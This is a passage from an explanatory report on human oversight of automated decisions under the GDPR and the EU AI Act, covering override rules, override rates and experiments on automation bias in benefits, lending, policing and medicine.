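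In June, a joint draft report in Parliament largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions proposed in an earlier committee draft, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). Parliament must agree its position before negotiations with the Council can begin, as The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reported in October. Article 22 therefore still has its original wording, and the Commission's version looks unlikely to be adopted.

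### A gate or a switch

Article 14 of the AI Act also requires a human, but for a different purpose. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) explain the difference in terms of the human's causal role. They call a human in the loop constitutive, because every decision must pass through that person, and a human on the loop corrective, because that person can change what the process would otherwise do.

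Requiring a handler's approval to suspend payments can look almost identical on a screen to letting the suspension take effect unless the handler objects in time. But if the handler doesn't respond, the claimant is still paid under the first arrangement and not under the second.

Baum and Laux argue that the wording of Article 22 naturally suggests a gate, while effective oversight under Article 14 calls for a switch, operated by someone with the preparation and ability to intervene. An arrangement can therefore do well under one article and badly under the other:

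| Arrangement at the benefits office | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act Article 14 |
|---|---|---|
| A handler examines each claim and confirms or rejects the suspension | Not solely automated | Can comply |
| A handler confirms each suspension without looking | Solely automated, under the guidelines | Ineffective oversight |
| The software suspends claims while a trained official monitors it and can intervene | Solely automated | Can comply |
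| The software suspends claims and nobody monitors it | Solely automated | Does not comply |

An office is most likely to misjudge the case in the third row. It could spend heavily on good monitoring and satisfy the AI Act, yet still need an exception under Article 22 of the GDPR for every suspension.

Baum and Laux suggest that a perfunctory gate can satisfy Article 22. That fits the article's wording, but the guidelines and the Amsterdam court already require more. Their claim that oversight is always corrective is also hard to reconcile with Article 14's special rule for remote biometric identification, since the two people who must confirm a match are gates. They accept that one person can hold both roles, but warn that someone who helps run a process has less critical distance from it. They sensibly suggest that a second, independent person look for patterns across decisions, which is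 especially useful where one handler confirms hundreds of them.

They also distinguish reviewers who form their own judgment alongside the system from those whose judgment the system has shaped. After years of reading fraud scores, a handler may come to rely on the software's criteria for a suspicious claim, even when overriding a score. None of the legal tests deals with this directly. A reviewer could meet all five of the UK regulator's criteria and still be a poor independent check.

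Under the European Commission's draft guidelines of 19 May 2026, having a human decision-maker makes much less difference to whether a system is high-risk than to whether Article 22 applies. The Commission has consulted on the draft but has not yet published a final version. If the final version keeps this position, a benefits office that adds a genuine decision-maker will fall outside Article 22 but will still be subject to the AI Act's high-risk duties once they apply in December 2027. Until then, a claimant who loses the protection of Article 22 cannot rely on those duties.

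### A loan officer with 200 scores a day

Suppose a bank's software scores loan applications and recommends whether to lend. An officer confirms 200 of these recommendations a day, and the bank argues that its decisions are therefore not solely automated. The tests differ in wording and legal force, and no single one contains every condition below, but they overlap a good deal:

| Condition | Where it appears | What the bank would need |
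|---|---|---|
| The person acts before the decision takes effect | ICO; passenger-data ruling | No applicant gets an answer until the officer has decided |
| They have authority to change it | EU guidelines; ICO; California | The officer can lend against a bad score without a penalty |
| They are competent | EU guidelines; ICO; California; Uber ruling | Training in what the score measures and where it fails |
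| They consider relevant information, not just the output | EU guidelines; ICO; California | Access to the application and supporting documents, and use of them |
| They consider each case | ICO; passenger-data ruling | Enough time for all 200 |
| They have a real influence on results | EU guidelines; ICO | Refusals that depend on more than the score |
| The organisation can prove it | ICO; passenger-data ruling; Uber ruling | Records of what the officer examined and why they decided |

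The bank's biggest problem is time. Even working eight hours without a break, an officer with 200 decisions a day has two minutes and 24 seconds for each. None of these sources sets a minimum, and two minutes may be enough to confirm a small loan to a long-standing customer with a steady salary, but it is not enough to read a self-employed applicant's accounts and work out whether the software has wrongly assessed an irregular income. The bank could hardly claim that the officer considered all the relevant data in such a case.

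The officer's agreement with the software would not by itself prove that the review was not meaningful. But at 200 recommendations a day, the officer would see 4,000 over 20 working days, and if 2% were wrong, about 80 would be mistakes. If the officer had changed none of the recommendations, the bank would need very good records to persuade a court that the officer had actually reviewed them.

It would be better to concentrate the officer's time on refusals. If 40 of the 200 recommendations are refusals, the officer could spend 12 minutes on each. The bank would then have to admit that its approvals are solely automated and rely on an exception, probably necessity for the contract or the applicants' consent. That seems more honest than claiming a review that lasts seconds, and the officer would be reviewing the decisions where a mistake is most likely to hurt the applicant. Reviewing only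 refusals would miss loans that people cannot afford, so the officer should also review the largest and riskiest approvals.

Under the SCHUFA ruling, an outside agency's score may already be a decision if the bank refuses nearly everyone who scores badly. The agency's legal position would then depend partly on how often the bank's officers depart from its scores, although the agency does not employ those officers or see their files.

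Borrowers in the EU also have a newer protection that applies even when a decision is not based solely on automated processing. Under the 2023 Consumer Credit Directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, a consumer can request human intervention, including an explanation and a review of the decision, whenever a creditworthiness assessment involves automated processing of personal data. The bank cannot remove that right by having an officer confirm the score, however long the officer spends on it.

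## Legal limits on overriding

Even a case handler with the time and authority to examine every claim cannot change results at will. The AI Act limits the oversight powers it requires. Older rules of health, criminal, administrative and safety law can also restrict which way a supervisor may change a result and what they must do first.

### Proportionality and the instructions for use

Article 14(4) requires a provider to enable supervisors to use their powers, but only "as appropriate and proportionate". Some flexibility is unavoidable because the article covers systems as different as exam-marking software and the safety components of lifts. *Human oversight of AI systems*, an article on the Polish legal website In Principle, gives the example of software that decides pay rises, where oversight would check only that the overall results keep to a set level of parity, without examining individual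 decisions. That may be a sensible use of supervisors' time, but they would still need a way to correct a rise that the software had based on someone else's appraisal. Article 14 refers to "any particular situation", and a mistaken pay decision can affect an employee for years.

A provider almost certainly could not sell a high-risk system whose results nobody can change. Article 14(1) requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively, and that paragraph has no proportionality qualifier. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026), a paper on penalties and human oversight, notes that Article 14 requires that a human be able to override, but not that a human be present. The law firm Arthur Cox reports that the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 treat human oversight as a prerequisite for compliance. Proportionality therefore affects the form of the controls but does not create an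 exemption like the one for impossibility in Brazil's Senate text.

A provider could probably leave out a particular control if something else serves the same purpose. For example, if the benefits software only displays a recommendation and the handler enters the decision in a separate payment system, the software needs no override field because the handler can enter "pay" there. But if the software suspends claims itself and gives the handler only a "confirm" button, the provider has a problem, because requiring a sign-off does not by itself amount to oversight.

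A non-binding guide from Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), is stricter than the Act. It calls for every system to have a mechanism for immediate deactivation, and generally recommends a human in the loop for high-risk uses. In its example, software proposes an amount of aid for a family, and an official must validate the amount against the family's economic and social circumstances.

Article 26(1) limits overriding in a different way, by requiring deployers to follow the instructions for use. The provider has tested the system for certain uses and should know where it fails. If the instructions require handlers to check the medical evidence before changing a score, the office should make sure that they do. Andrews, in *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, adds that how closely someone followed the instructions will matter if the system causes harm. But a provider could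 not use the instructions to remove the power to override. An instruction never to depart from scores above 90, for example, would conflict with the provider's duty under Article 14.

Lawyers disagree about whether the office must carry out oversight measures that the instructions leave to it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that the duty to follow instructions does not clearly extend to complex oversight mechanisms, so a provider could specify a measure that no deployer has to adopt. This seems too pessimistic. Article 26(3) gives deployers freedom in how they implement the provider's measures, which would be odd wording if implementing them were optional. AESIA also believes that deployers must implement them. Still, the Act never states the duty outright, so an office facing an expensive measure might argue that it doesn't have to adopt it.

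### Two people for a face match

Article 14 sets a minimum number of people only for remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), two people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it, because a wrong match can have significant consequences for the person, according to *Recital 73* on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Suppose national law lets a stadium use face recognition to find banned fans, and two guards must both approve a match before anyone acts on it. Either guard can still reject the match alone, so the rule restricts acting on the system's output but not overriding it.

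If each guard wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and they judge independently, both will confirm only one in a hundred. Out of 1,000 false matches, the stadium would stop about 10 innocent people, instead of about 100 with one guard. If the second guard sees the first guard's answer and copies it, the stadium would again stop about 100. "Separately" should therefore mean that neither guard knows what the other decided. The recital is not very strict about this. It allows one of the two to be the person operating the system, says the check should not cause unnecessary burden or delay, and accepts that automatic log entries may be enough. But two entries four seconds apart would not show that both people compared the faces.

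The exemption for police, migration, border and asylum work applies only where EU or national law considers the rule disproportionate, so a police chief cannot grant it. An exemption is understandable in some cases, such as when a small station has one officer on duty at night. But police and border guards are among the most likely users of this technology, and a false match can lead to an arrest or a refused entry. Legislators could have exempted only urgent cases and required a second check within hours.

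Whatever happens to the two-person rule, Article 26(10) sets further limits on police who search recorded footage for a suspect. They need authorisation from a judicial or administrative authority within 48 hours at the latest, unless they are making an initial identification based on objective facts linked to the offence. If the authority refuses, they must stop immediately and delete the personal data linked to the search. Even an officer who is sure that the match is right cannot override the refusal. Police also may not base a decision that has an adverse legal effect solely on the system's output.

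### Rules that work in one direction

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another competent health professional may make that decision, after considering the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances. Software may still approve care by itself. Texas passed a similar ban on automated denials in 2025, and Arizona has required a medical director to review such denials individually since July 2026.

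These laws restrict the software and the insurer more than the clinician. A physician in California can approve treatment that the software would refuse, or refuse treatment that it would approve, but may never see requests that the insurer approves automatically. The laws treat approvals and denials differently because a wrong approval mostly costs money, while a wrong denial can leave someone without treatment. However, federal law displaces many state insurance rules for Medicare Advantage plans and for employers that fund their own health plans, so SB 1120 would probably not have helped the patients in the naviHealth case.

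Spain's VioGén system comes closer to a true one-way override. When a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner, police ask her questions and the software assigns a level of risk. AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020* (2020) explained that officers could raise the level by hand if they believed the danger was greater. Under the police protocol of 2019, they apparently could not lower it. Wrongly lowering the level is the more serious error because it may leave a woman unprotected from a man who then kills her, while wrongly raising it wastes some patrols.

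A new protocol replaced the 2019 one on 30 June 2025, so the ban on lowering the level still applies only if the new text repeats it. Ministerio del Interior's *Instrucción 1/2025, de la Secretaría de Estado de Seguridad* (2025) makes the protective measures for each level compulsory. If they were optional, an officer who thought a level too high but could not lower it could skip the patrols. The protocol also provides for later reassessments, which can change a woman's level as her circumstances change.

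Letting officers raise the software's risk level but not lower it has drawbacks. According to The Star's *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025), VioGén had more than 100,000 active cases in November 2024, and about 85% of the women were in the groups facing little risk. If officers raised the level for just 2% of those women, the same police force would have to give about 1,700 more women greater protection. The rule also leaves the software's overestimates in place until the next assessment. Officers who want a lower level can still get around the rule by answering "no" to a doubtful question before the software calculates the risk.

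The benefits office could adopt a rule of this kind, letting handlers change "suspend" to "pay" but not "pay" to "suspend". It would then miss some fraud that an experienced handler would have spotted. It is uncertain whether Article 14 allows a provider to enforce this rule in the software, because the article does not limit overriding to one direction. A software lock that only stops handlers from overriding against claimants would be much easier to defend as "appropriate" than one that stops them from overriding in claimants' favour.

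### Giving reasons or asking permission

American courts have for years used risk scores, many of them calculated with simple points formulas, to help decide whom to release before trial and how to sentence offenders. In New Jersey, a judge who sets release conditions contrary to the risk assessment's recommendation must explain why in the release order. Virginia's sentencing guidelines, which include a risk score for some nonviolent offences, require a written explanation for any sentence outside the recommended range. A defendant there cannot appeal on the ground that the judge ignored the guidelines, so the duty creates a record but exposes the judge to little risk.

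In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed a judge to consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, but not to let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. A judge who uses the score must explain what other factors independently support the sentence. New Jersey instead requires extra written explanation from judges who disagree with its tool.

Some organisations require approval as well as reasons. Federal probation officers need a manager's consent to supervise someone at a different level from the one their risk tool assigns. If the benefits office required a manager's approval before a handler's "pay" took effect, the manager would in effect hold the power to override. That could be lawful, like making team leaders the supervisors, but the claimant would have to wait for two people instead of one.

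A record of each override can show a claimant why the office suspended a payment, help managers spot a handler who favours friends, and show the provider where its software goes wrong. But the duty to record can also discourage handlers from overriding. If accepting a recommendation takes one click and the override form takes ten minutes, five overrides take 50 minutes of a handler's day. A tired handler who is unsure about a claim therefore has a reason to accept the recommendation.

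A score can have this effect even without a form. In Spain's Basque Country, police assess violence against women with 20 questions worth up to 48 points. AlgorithmWatch's *Basque Country* reports that the results go to the judge as evidence in every case. The judge can disagree, but if he or she refuses protection to a woman with a high score and the man attacks her, anyone who opens the file will see the score. A judge who follows a low score has some protection from blame if the woman is later attacked. The record is fair in itself, but it makes judges much easier to blame for some mistakes than for others.

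The software can log the proposed and final actions automatically, as AESIA recommends, without taking up the handler's time. Whether the handler must also give written reasons should depend on how the decision affects the claimant, not on whether the handler agreed with the software. The office could require a short explanation for every suspension, including those the software recommended, and only a category such as "new medical evidence" for a payment. It should also keep the records for longer than six months, the minimum Article 26(6) sets for system logs, because a benefit dispute can easily last longer.

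### Like cases and open minds

An override is a decision, so equality law applies to it. Suppose the software recommends suspending 100 claimants from each of two ethnic groups, all with similar files. If handlers override 30 of the recommendations for one group and 10 for the other, the office will suspend 70 people from the first group and 90 from the second. The office may have discriminated even if each override looks kind on its own. Researchers have found biased overrides in practice.

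Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, raised a similar concern about VioGén in a summary published by the AI Incident Database. It warned that without clear instructions on when to intervene, officers can bring bias back into the system, and women may receive different scores depending on who files their case.

An override meant to prevent discrimination can still be unlawful. In 2003 the city of New Haven held promotion exams for firefighters, and white candidates did much better than black candidates. The city discarded the results, partly because it feared being sued for discrimination. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that this was unlawful discrimination, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable. An American employer that throws out an AI ranking because of the racial mix at the top could face the same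 argument. The employer would be safer showing that the ranking is a poor measure of ability to do the job, and replacing it for everyone.

Public bodies also have a broader duty to treat like cases alike. The EU's Court of Justice held in *Dansk Rørindustri* (2005) that an authority may not depart from its own rules of practice in an individual case without reasons compatible with equal treatment. If the software applies the benefits office's published criteria, a handler who departs from them for one claimant should be able to explain how that claim differs.

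Administrative law also limits how far an office can restrict overrides, because officials with discretion may not bind it completely in advance. In the leading British case, *British Oxygen* (1970), a ministry refused investment grants for any item costing less than £25, and a company that had spent over £4 million on gas cylinders at about £20 each challenged the policy. The House of Lords upheld the refusal, but only because officials had been willing to listen to the company's case for an exception. A benefits office that told handlers always to follow the software would break this rule, because handlers could not consider exceptions.

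Under German law, an authority may generally issue a fully automated decision only if legislation permits it and an official would have no discretion to exercise. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises a practical argument for keeping a person involved, made by Melanie Fink, a professor of European law. People are not very good at double-checking the accuracy of algorithmic outputs, she argues, but they can provide the "ear" that affected persons have a right to.

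The two duties are compatible if the office writes down the usual grounds for an override and lets handlers go beyond them for a good reason. When an override reveals a general fault, such as software misreading foreign medical certificates, the office should correct it for every claimant, not only the one whose case exposed it. AESIA suggests showing officials how consistent the system's predictions are for families with similar characteristics. Showing them how consistent their own final decisions are would be just as useful.

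### Safe stops and locked protections

The power to stop a system also has limits, because Article 14(4)(e) requires the stop to end in a safe state. Switching the system off may not be enough. If the software in an insulin pump, another of AESIA's examples, has proposed an overdose, stopping the pump could save the patient. But a patient with type 1 diabetes who gets no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours. The provider therefore has to plan for what follows the stop, perhaps a fixed low dose and an alarm telling the patient to inject by hand. The same guide also calls for a continuity plan alongside immediate deactivation.

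AI agents can make a safe stop harder still. *Regulating AI Agents* explains that rolling a system back requires a clearly defined safe state to return to, and that rollback may be impossible once an agent has taken irreversible actions. For example, an agent moving a company's customer records may have deleted the originals before it finished copying them, and stopping it then could be worse than letting it finish. A sensible provider would divide such work into steps that each leave the data usable, and let the supervisor stop the agent between them. Automatic kill switches, which shut a system down after a triggering event, are also limited because someone must specify the event in advance.

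Engineers design some protective functions to be hard to override. American nuclear rules require a reactor's protection system, once triggered, to complete its protective sequence, and operators must then act deliberately to return the plant to normal. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident shows the danger of intervening too soon. Emergency pumps began cooling the reactor automatically, but operators misread their instruments, thought there was too much water and cut the flow, and part of the core melted.

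The opposite mistake can be just as deadly. On two Boeing 737 MAX flights in 2018 and 2019, software meant to prevent a stall repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor. The pilots did not regain control, and 346 people died. EU rules for automatic emergency braking in cars are a compromise. The driver must be able to override the braking, but can switch the system off only through a sequence of actions, and it comes back on the next time the car starts.

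The words "appropriate and proportionate" can be read to allow locks of this kind, since the purpose of oversight is to reduce danger. A provider should have to show that harm is more likely to come from people disabling the function than from the function acting wrongly. That is plausible for a reactor's emergency cooling. A provider of fraud software could not make the same case for locking a suspension, because the lock would protect the office's money, while any mistake would harm the claimant.

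## Whether supervisors notice errors and act on them

Most supervisors can change an output, but in the few public systems with known override rates, they rarely do. Experiments give a better idea of why, because researchers know which outputs are wrong.

### Override rates in public systems

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The software scored facts such as age, disability and time out of work. Clerks were supposed to make the final decision, but they reportedly changed only about 0.6% of the results.

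This was despite dissatisfaction with the system. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* reports that in the government's own evaluation, 44% of local job centres found profiling useless in their daily work and 80% concluded that the system should change. Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* lists heavy workloads, too little training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation as obstacles to overriding.

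The 0.6% figure may also understate the clerks' influence. According to Niklas, in *Profiling the unemployed*, many clerks let the computer decide, but others treated the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected. A clerk who adjusted the profile by choosing different answers during the interview would have changed the result without overriding it.

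Two Spanish systems have somewhat higher override rates. Catalonia's prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate risks such as an inmate committing another violent crime. Staff reportedly depart from its result in about 3% of assessments. Police reportedly change about 5% of the risk levels that VioGén assigns in cases of partner violence. If officers could only raise a level, as the 2019 protocol apparently provided, the 5% figure omits every case in which an officer thought the level was too high.

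A low override rate does not by itself show that supervisors are failing, because a system that is nearly always right needs few corrections. Suppose supervisors override six outputs in every 1,000, as in Poland, and every override corrects a mistake:

| Wrong outputs per 1,000 | Share of mistakes corrected | Mistakes left |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 60% | 4 |
| 50 | 12% | 44 |
| 200 | 3% | 194 |

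The same override rate is therefore consistent with perfect supervision and with almost none. To find out which it has, an office needs to know how often the system is wrong. It could ask experienced staff to decide a random sample of cases without seeing the system's output, then investigate the cases where they disagree with it. Few organisations publish this kind of information. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, still list the frequency of overriding among the topics they would like to survey practitioners about.

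### Fair and discriminatory advice

In 2023 the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist a system that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe the experiment in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. They first had 528 members of the public do timed sums and play a game in which they could repay or keep borrowed money. They then showed 12 pairs of these people to 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, and asked which person in each pair they would hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of their choices had done.

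Of the professionals, 460 decided alone, and 474 received advice from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. Another 477 received advice from a "generic" system that used both, favouring men strongly and Germans to a lesser extent. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the system could lead them to discriminate. The screen also showed how much each characteristic, including gender, had raised or lowered an applicant's grade.

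The professionals were just as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women. Those who used the fair system showed no such preference, and those who used the discriminatory system favoured men. The discriminatory system also led to discrimination against Italian applicants, while the fair one did not reduce nationality bias.

Participants often rejected the system's advice, though. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that this was algorithm aversion, a reluctance to accept a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. That fits the low level of agreement, but the discriminatory advice still changed whom people chose. Supervisors can evidently reject many outputs and still be influenced by the system's prejudice, so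 a high override rate does not prove good supervision either.

The payment scheme may explain part of this. It rewarded professionals for choosing people who performed well, and the discriminatory model predicted performance more accurately than the fair one (about 91% against 85%), so they had no financial reason to reject its advice. That is a limitation of the experiment, but many employers create the same incentive. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people saw their role as representing their employer, were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, and asked for more guidance on when to override.

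The models were random forests, a statistical technique that long predates today's language models, so the study is dated as a test of technology. The professionals' willingness to go along with discrimination they could see on the screen is probably less dated.

### Doctors and wrong diagnoses

Medicine allows clearer tests of automation bias, because surgery or a panel of specialists can often establish the right answer. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a 2023 study of clinicians in which automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors made with AI. The figure is accurate, but the full results are less alarming.

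Researchers at Peking University Third Hospital asked 40 clinicians from 20 hospitals to look for a torn ligament in 200 knee MRI cases. Each clinician read every case twice, once with AI and once without, in random order and 14 days apart, which produced 8,000 pairs of diagnoses. They counted a pair as automation bias when the clinician was right without AI but wrong after seeing an incorrect AI diagnosis.

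Automation bias accounted for 132 of the 290 errors made with AI, or 45.5%. But the AI also corrected 833 diagnoses that clinicians had got wrong alone, and average accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. That share was large partly because the AI had removed so many other errors.

The clinicians also resisted the AI's mistakes fairly well. When they had been right on their own and the AI was wrong, they kept the right answer about three times in four. Some of the 132 cases may not have been automation bias, since people change their minds about difficult scans. In about 0.8% of the pairs, a clinician who had been wrong alone switched to the right answer after seeing a wrong one from the AI, and the AI is very unlikely to have caused that change.

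Most worryingly, all 20 clinicians interviewed afterwards denied that the AI had misled them, although it had misled each participant about three times on average. Before the test, the researchers had shown them examples of the AI's mistakes and told them not to rely on it completely.

Another older experiment found a stronger effect. EDPS's *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection authority for its own institutions, describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggested ratings. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, at every level of experience.

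#### Newer experiments

The problem persists with more recent tools. Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, had nine radiologists look for bulges in the brain's arteries on 20 scans, with and without a commercial AI program. The program raised at least one false alarm in half of the cases. The false alarms made the radiologists more likely to suspect a bulge, and the less experienced ones recommended more follow-up. Nine radiologists are too few to estimate the size of the effect in other hospitals.

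In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, 44 doctors diagnosed written cases with advice from ChatGPT that they were free to ignore. All of them had completed 20 hours of training in AI. One group received only correct advice, while the other received advice with deliberate errors in half of the cases. Average accuracy was about 85% in the first group and 73% in the second. Newer models make fewer mistakes than the one in the trial, but that could give doctors less practice at spotting them.

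University of Washington researchers reported in 2025 on an experiment in which 528 people chose between job candidates. Participants picked candidates from each racial group at equal rates when they decided alone or with neutral advice from a simulated AI. When the advice imitated racial biases found in real systems, they favoured the same group as the system up to 90% of the time. They complied far more than participants in the Commission's experiment, perhaps because the candidates were similarly qualified and they had little else to base a choice on.

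All these experiments concern errors of commission, in which people see a wrong output and follow it. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, also describes errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the system did not detect it. These may well be more common in an office that examines only flagged claims, and override rates never include them.

### Why supervisors miss errors or let them stand

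A supervisor needs evidence besides the output to notice errors. The knee clinicians could look at the scan and the patient's history, which may be why they usually resisted a wrong diagnosis. The professionals in the Commission's study saw the same few facts about each applicant that the system had used, so they had little basis for a better judgment. They also complained that they never learned how their decisions had turned out. A benefits handler who sees a fraud score and a summary, and never hears what happened to the claimant, is in much the same position.

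Lack of time is an obvious reason supervisors miss errors, but a quick review doesn't by itself show that they had too little time. The knee clinicians spent an average of 9.4 seconds on a scan with AI, compared with 14 seconds without it, and were more accurate with it. Saving time on easy cases is one of the main reasons to buy such a system. But people may also hurry through the cases the system gets wrong, because those look just as easy on the screen.

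Fluent explanations can make this worse, because a language model presents a wrong diagnosis in the same confident prose as a right one, often with plausible reasons. The trial in Pakistan is consistent with this explanation but does not show that fluency had an effect, because both groups read fluent advice. A better test would give one group only the diagnosis and another the same diagnosis with the model's reasoning.

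Supervisors may also lose the skill they need. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that the ability to override decays precisely when the system is good, because people get little practice. A study published in 2025 provides some evidence for this from four Polish endoscopy centres where doctors began using AI to find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found a growth fell from about 28% before AI was introduced to about 22% afterwards. The study was observational, so differences between the patients could explain part of the fall.

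Workload targets and fear of blame can stop supervisors from correcting errors they have noticed. The reported 1% target at naviHealth would have had this effect. The EDPS points out that people may hesitate to override a system because it could later turn out to have been right. Training in how to spot errors does not help a supervisor who has already spotted one but expects trouble for correcting it.

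### Remedies that researchers have tested

Advice on automation bias is much more common than tests of that advice. *Rethinking Cognitive Bias in Human–AI Cognitive Systems* found that the reviews it covered mostly present remedies as recommendations or design principles, without evaluating whether they work.

Explanations are the most popular remedy, and the results are mixed. AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy* describes a 2022–2023 survey experiment in which clinicians in 13 US states assessed nine cases of hospital patients. Deliberately biased AI made their diagnoses about 11 percentage points less accurate. Explanations that highlighted parts of the X-ray recovered only about two of those points, a gain that could have been due to chance.

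Explanations may work better if they tell people about the specific fault they are supposed to catch. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026) tested this with non-experts making parole decisions. In one part of the experiment, participants saw only the AI's recommendation to grant or deny parole. In another, they also saw whether its bias was low or high. The explanations made decisions fairer. But the researchers generated the bias ratings with random numbers, and real supervisors rarely have such a reliable label. The Commission's professionals knew that their system discriminated and followed it anyway, so the benefit of such explanations may depend on people wanting to be fair.

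Making people think before they see the advice has a better record. In a 2021 experiment at Harvard, participants relied less on wrong advice if they had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it. They also liked these designs least, which is a problem for a company selling the software. *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of hiring software, similarly found that how intensely people verified the system's output affected the quality of their decisions. Both studies used older systems, but making people think first doesn't depend on the technology. The benefits software could hide its recommendation until a handler has entered a provisional decision.

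Another option is to hide advice that is likely to mislead. The knee researchers identified the range of scores in which the model misled clinicians more often than it corrected them. They estimated from the existing answers that withholding the diagnosis in that range would reduce automation bias by 41.7%, but no clinician used the modified system. *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, a 2026 simulation, found that withholding poor predictions helps when the human is better than the AI, but that showing every prediction is preferable when the AI is better. A provider would therefore have to know how good its customers' staff are compared with the AI.

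The law relies on training more than any other remedy, but there is little evidence that it works. The knee clinicians had a briefing and the doctors in Pakistan had 20 hours of instruction, yet wrong advice misled both groups. Neither study included an untrained group for comparison, so training may have helped somewhat. In the University of Washington study, though, participants who took a short test of unconscious associations before choosing candidates were 13% more likely to pick people who did not fit racial stereotypes about the job.

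EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of its own study, recommends setting clearer rules on when to override and giving decision-makers data on their own performance and possible biases. These measures would address complaints the professionals made, but the experiment tested neither.

### The duty to keep supervisors aware

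Under Article 14(4)(b) of the AI Act, providers must enable supervisors "to remain aware" of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) believe this is the first EU legal rule to name a cognitive bias. They doubt it will be easy to apply or enforce.

A provider could try to comply with Article 14 just by putting a warning about automation bias in the manual or on the login screen. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk of this. They argue that a warning alone is not enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so providers must take measures that actually make automation bias less likely. The knee study supports their view, since clinicians who had received a warning were still misled without realising it.

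The duty also falls on an organisation that controls only some of the causes of automation bias. The software company designs the screen and writes the instructions, but the benefits office sets the workload, trains the handlers and decides how to hold them accountable. Article 14(4)(b) mentions only the provider. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 26(2) gives deployers a matching duty. That reading is reasonable, but a duty of awareness is an odd basis for requiring a deployer to halve a handler's caseload, which might reduce automation bias a great deal without making the handler any more aware of it.

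Laux and Ruschemeier also point out that the Act mentions over-reliance but not excessive distrust. A provider could reduce its legal risk by designing software that makes supervisors distrustful, leaving the deployer and affected persons to bear the harm when good outputs are rejected. The Commission's experiment shows that this harm is real, since some professionals overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that legislators may have accepted more human error to preserve human autonomy.

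#### Proving a breach

A provider that breaches Article 14 can face a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower cap for small companies. The authority would first have to prove the breach. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision rarely proves automation bias, because the supervisor might have made the same mistake without the AI. Re-enacting the process as an experiment would usually be too slow and expensive, and no standard test for automation bias exists. They conclude that courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine what supervisors were told about the bias and check the time stamps on their decisions for signs of inattention.

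Sometimes nobody can say what a supervisor would have decided without automation bias. In an example from earlier research, a hiring system's provider treats results as unfair if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, so the result fails the provider's test. But picking one more woman would make the rates equal, and a supervisor might reasonably decide that the process was fair. If the supervisor accepts the list, nobody can tell from the numbers whether this was automation bias or a sound judgment about a small sample.

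These problems are serious for a claimant who wants to show that automation bias caused a particular suspension. A market surveillance authority should have an easier task, because Article 14 imposes a duty about design and the authority does not need to show that any handler was biased. It can ask what the provider did to counter the bias and how the provider knows that it worked. A provider that had only added a warning message would struggle to answer.

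Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the harmonised standards refer to the current state of research on automation bias, so that providers have to keep up with it. They describe testing each oversight arrangement as a possible "gold standard", but expect little support for requiring such expensive tests for every high-risk system. But a modest test need not be very expensive. The software company could give handlers 200 old claims, including 20 for which the software's recommendation is known to be wrong. If handlers decide 15 of those 20 correctly without the recommendation but only five with it, the company has found a problem it should fix before sale. The test would work less well for questions of fairness, where people disagree about the right answer.

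Even a well-enforced duty would not cover tools that providers exempt from the high-risk rules, such as those that only compare completed decisions with earlier patterns. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that people may still rely too heavily on these tools. The exemption therefore rests on the assumption that people will resist the influence identified as a risk in Article 14(4)(b).

Testing before sale also cannot show what happens after two years of routine use. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* argues for continuously and rigorously assessing whether human control works, and warns that oversight without such assessment could even leave affected persons worse off. An EDPS checklist moves in this direction. According to DLA Piper, it asks organisations about logs, performance indicators and how they analyse the root causes of failures. If the benefits office used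 the override rate as its indicator, handlers could improve the figure by changing recommendations at random. The share of planted or later discovered mistakes that they corrected would be much harder to fake.

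## Whether overriding makes decisions better

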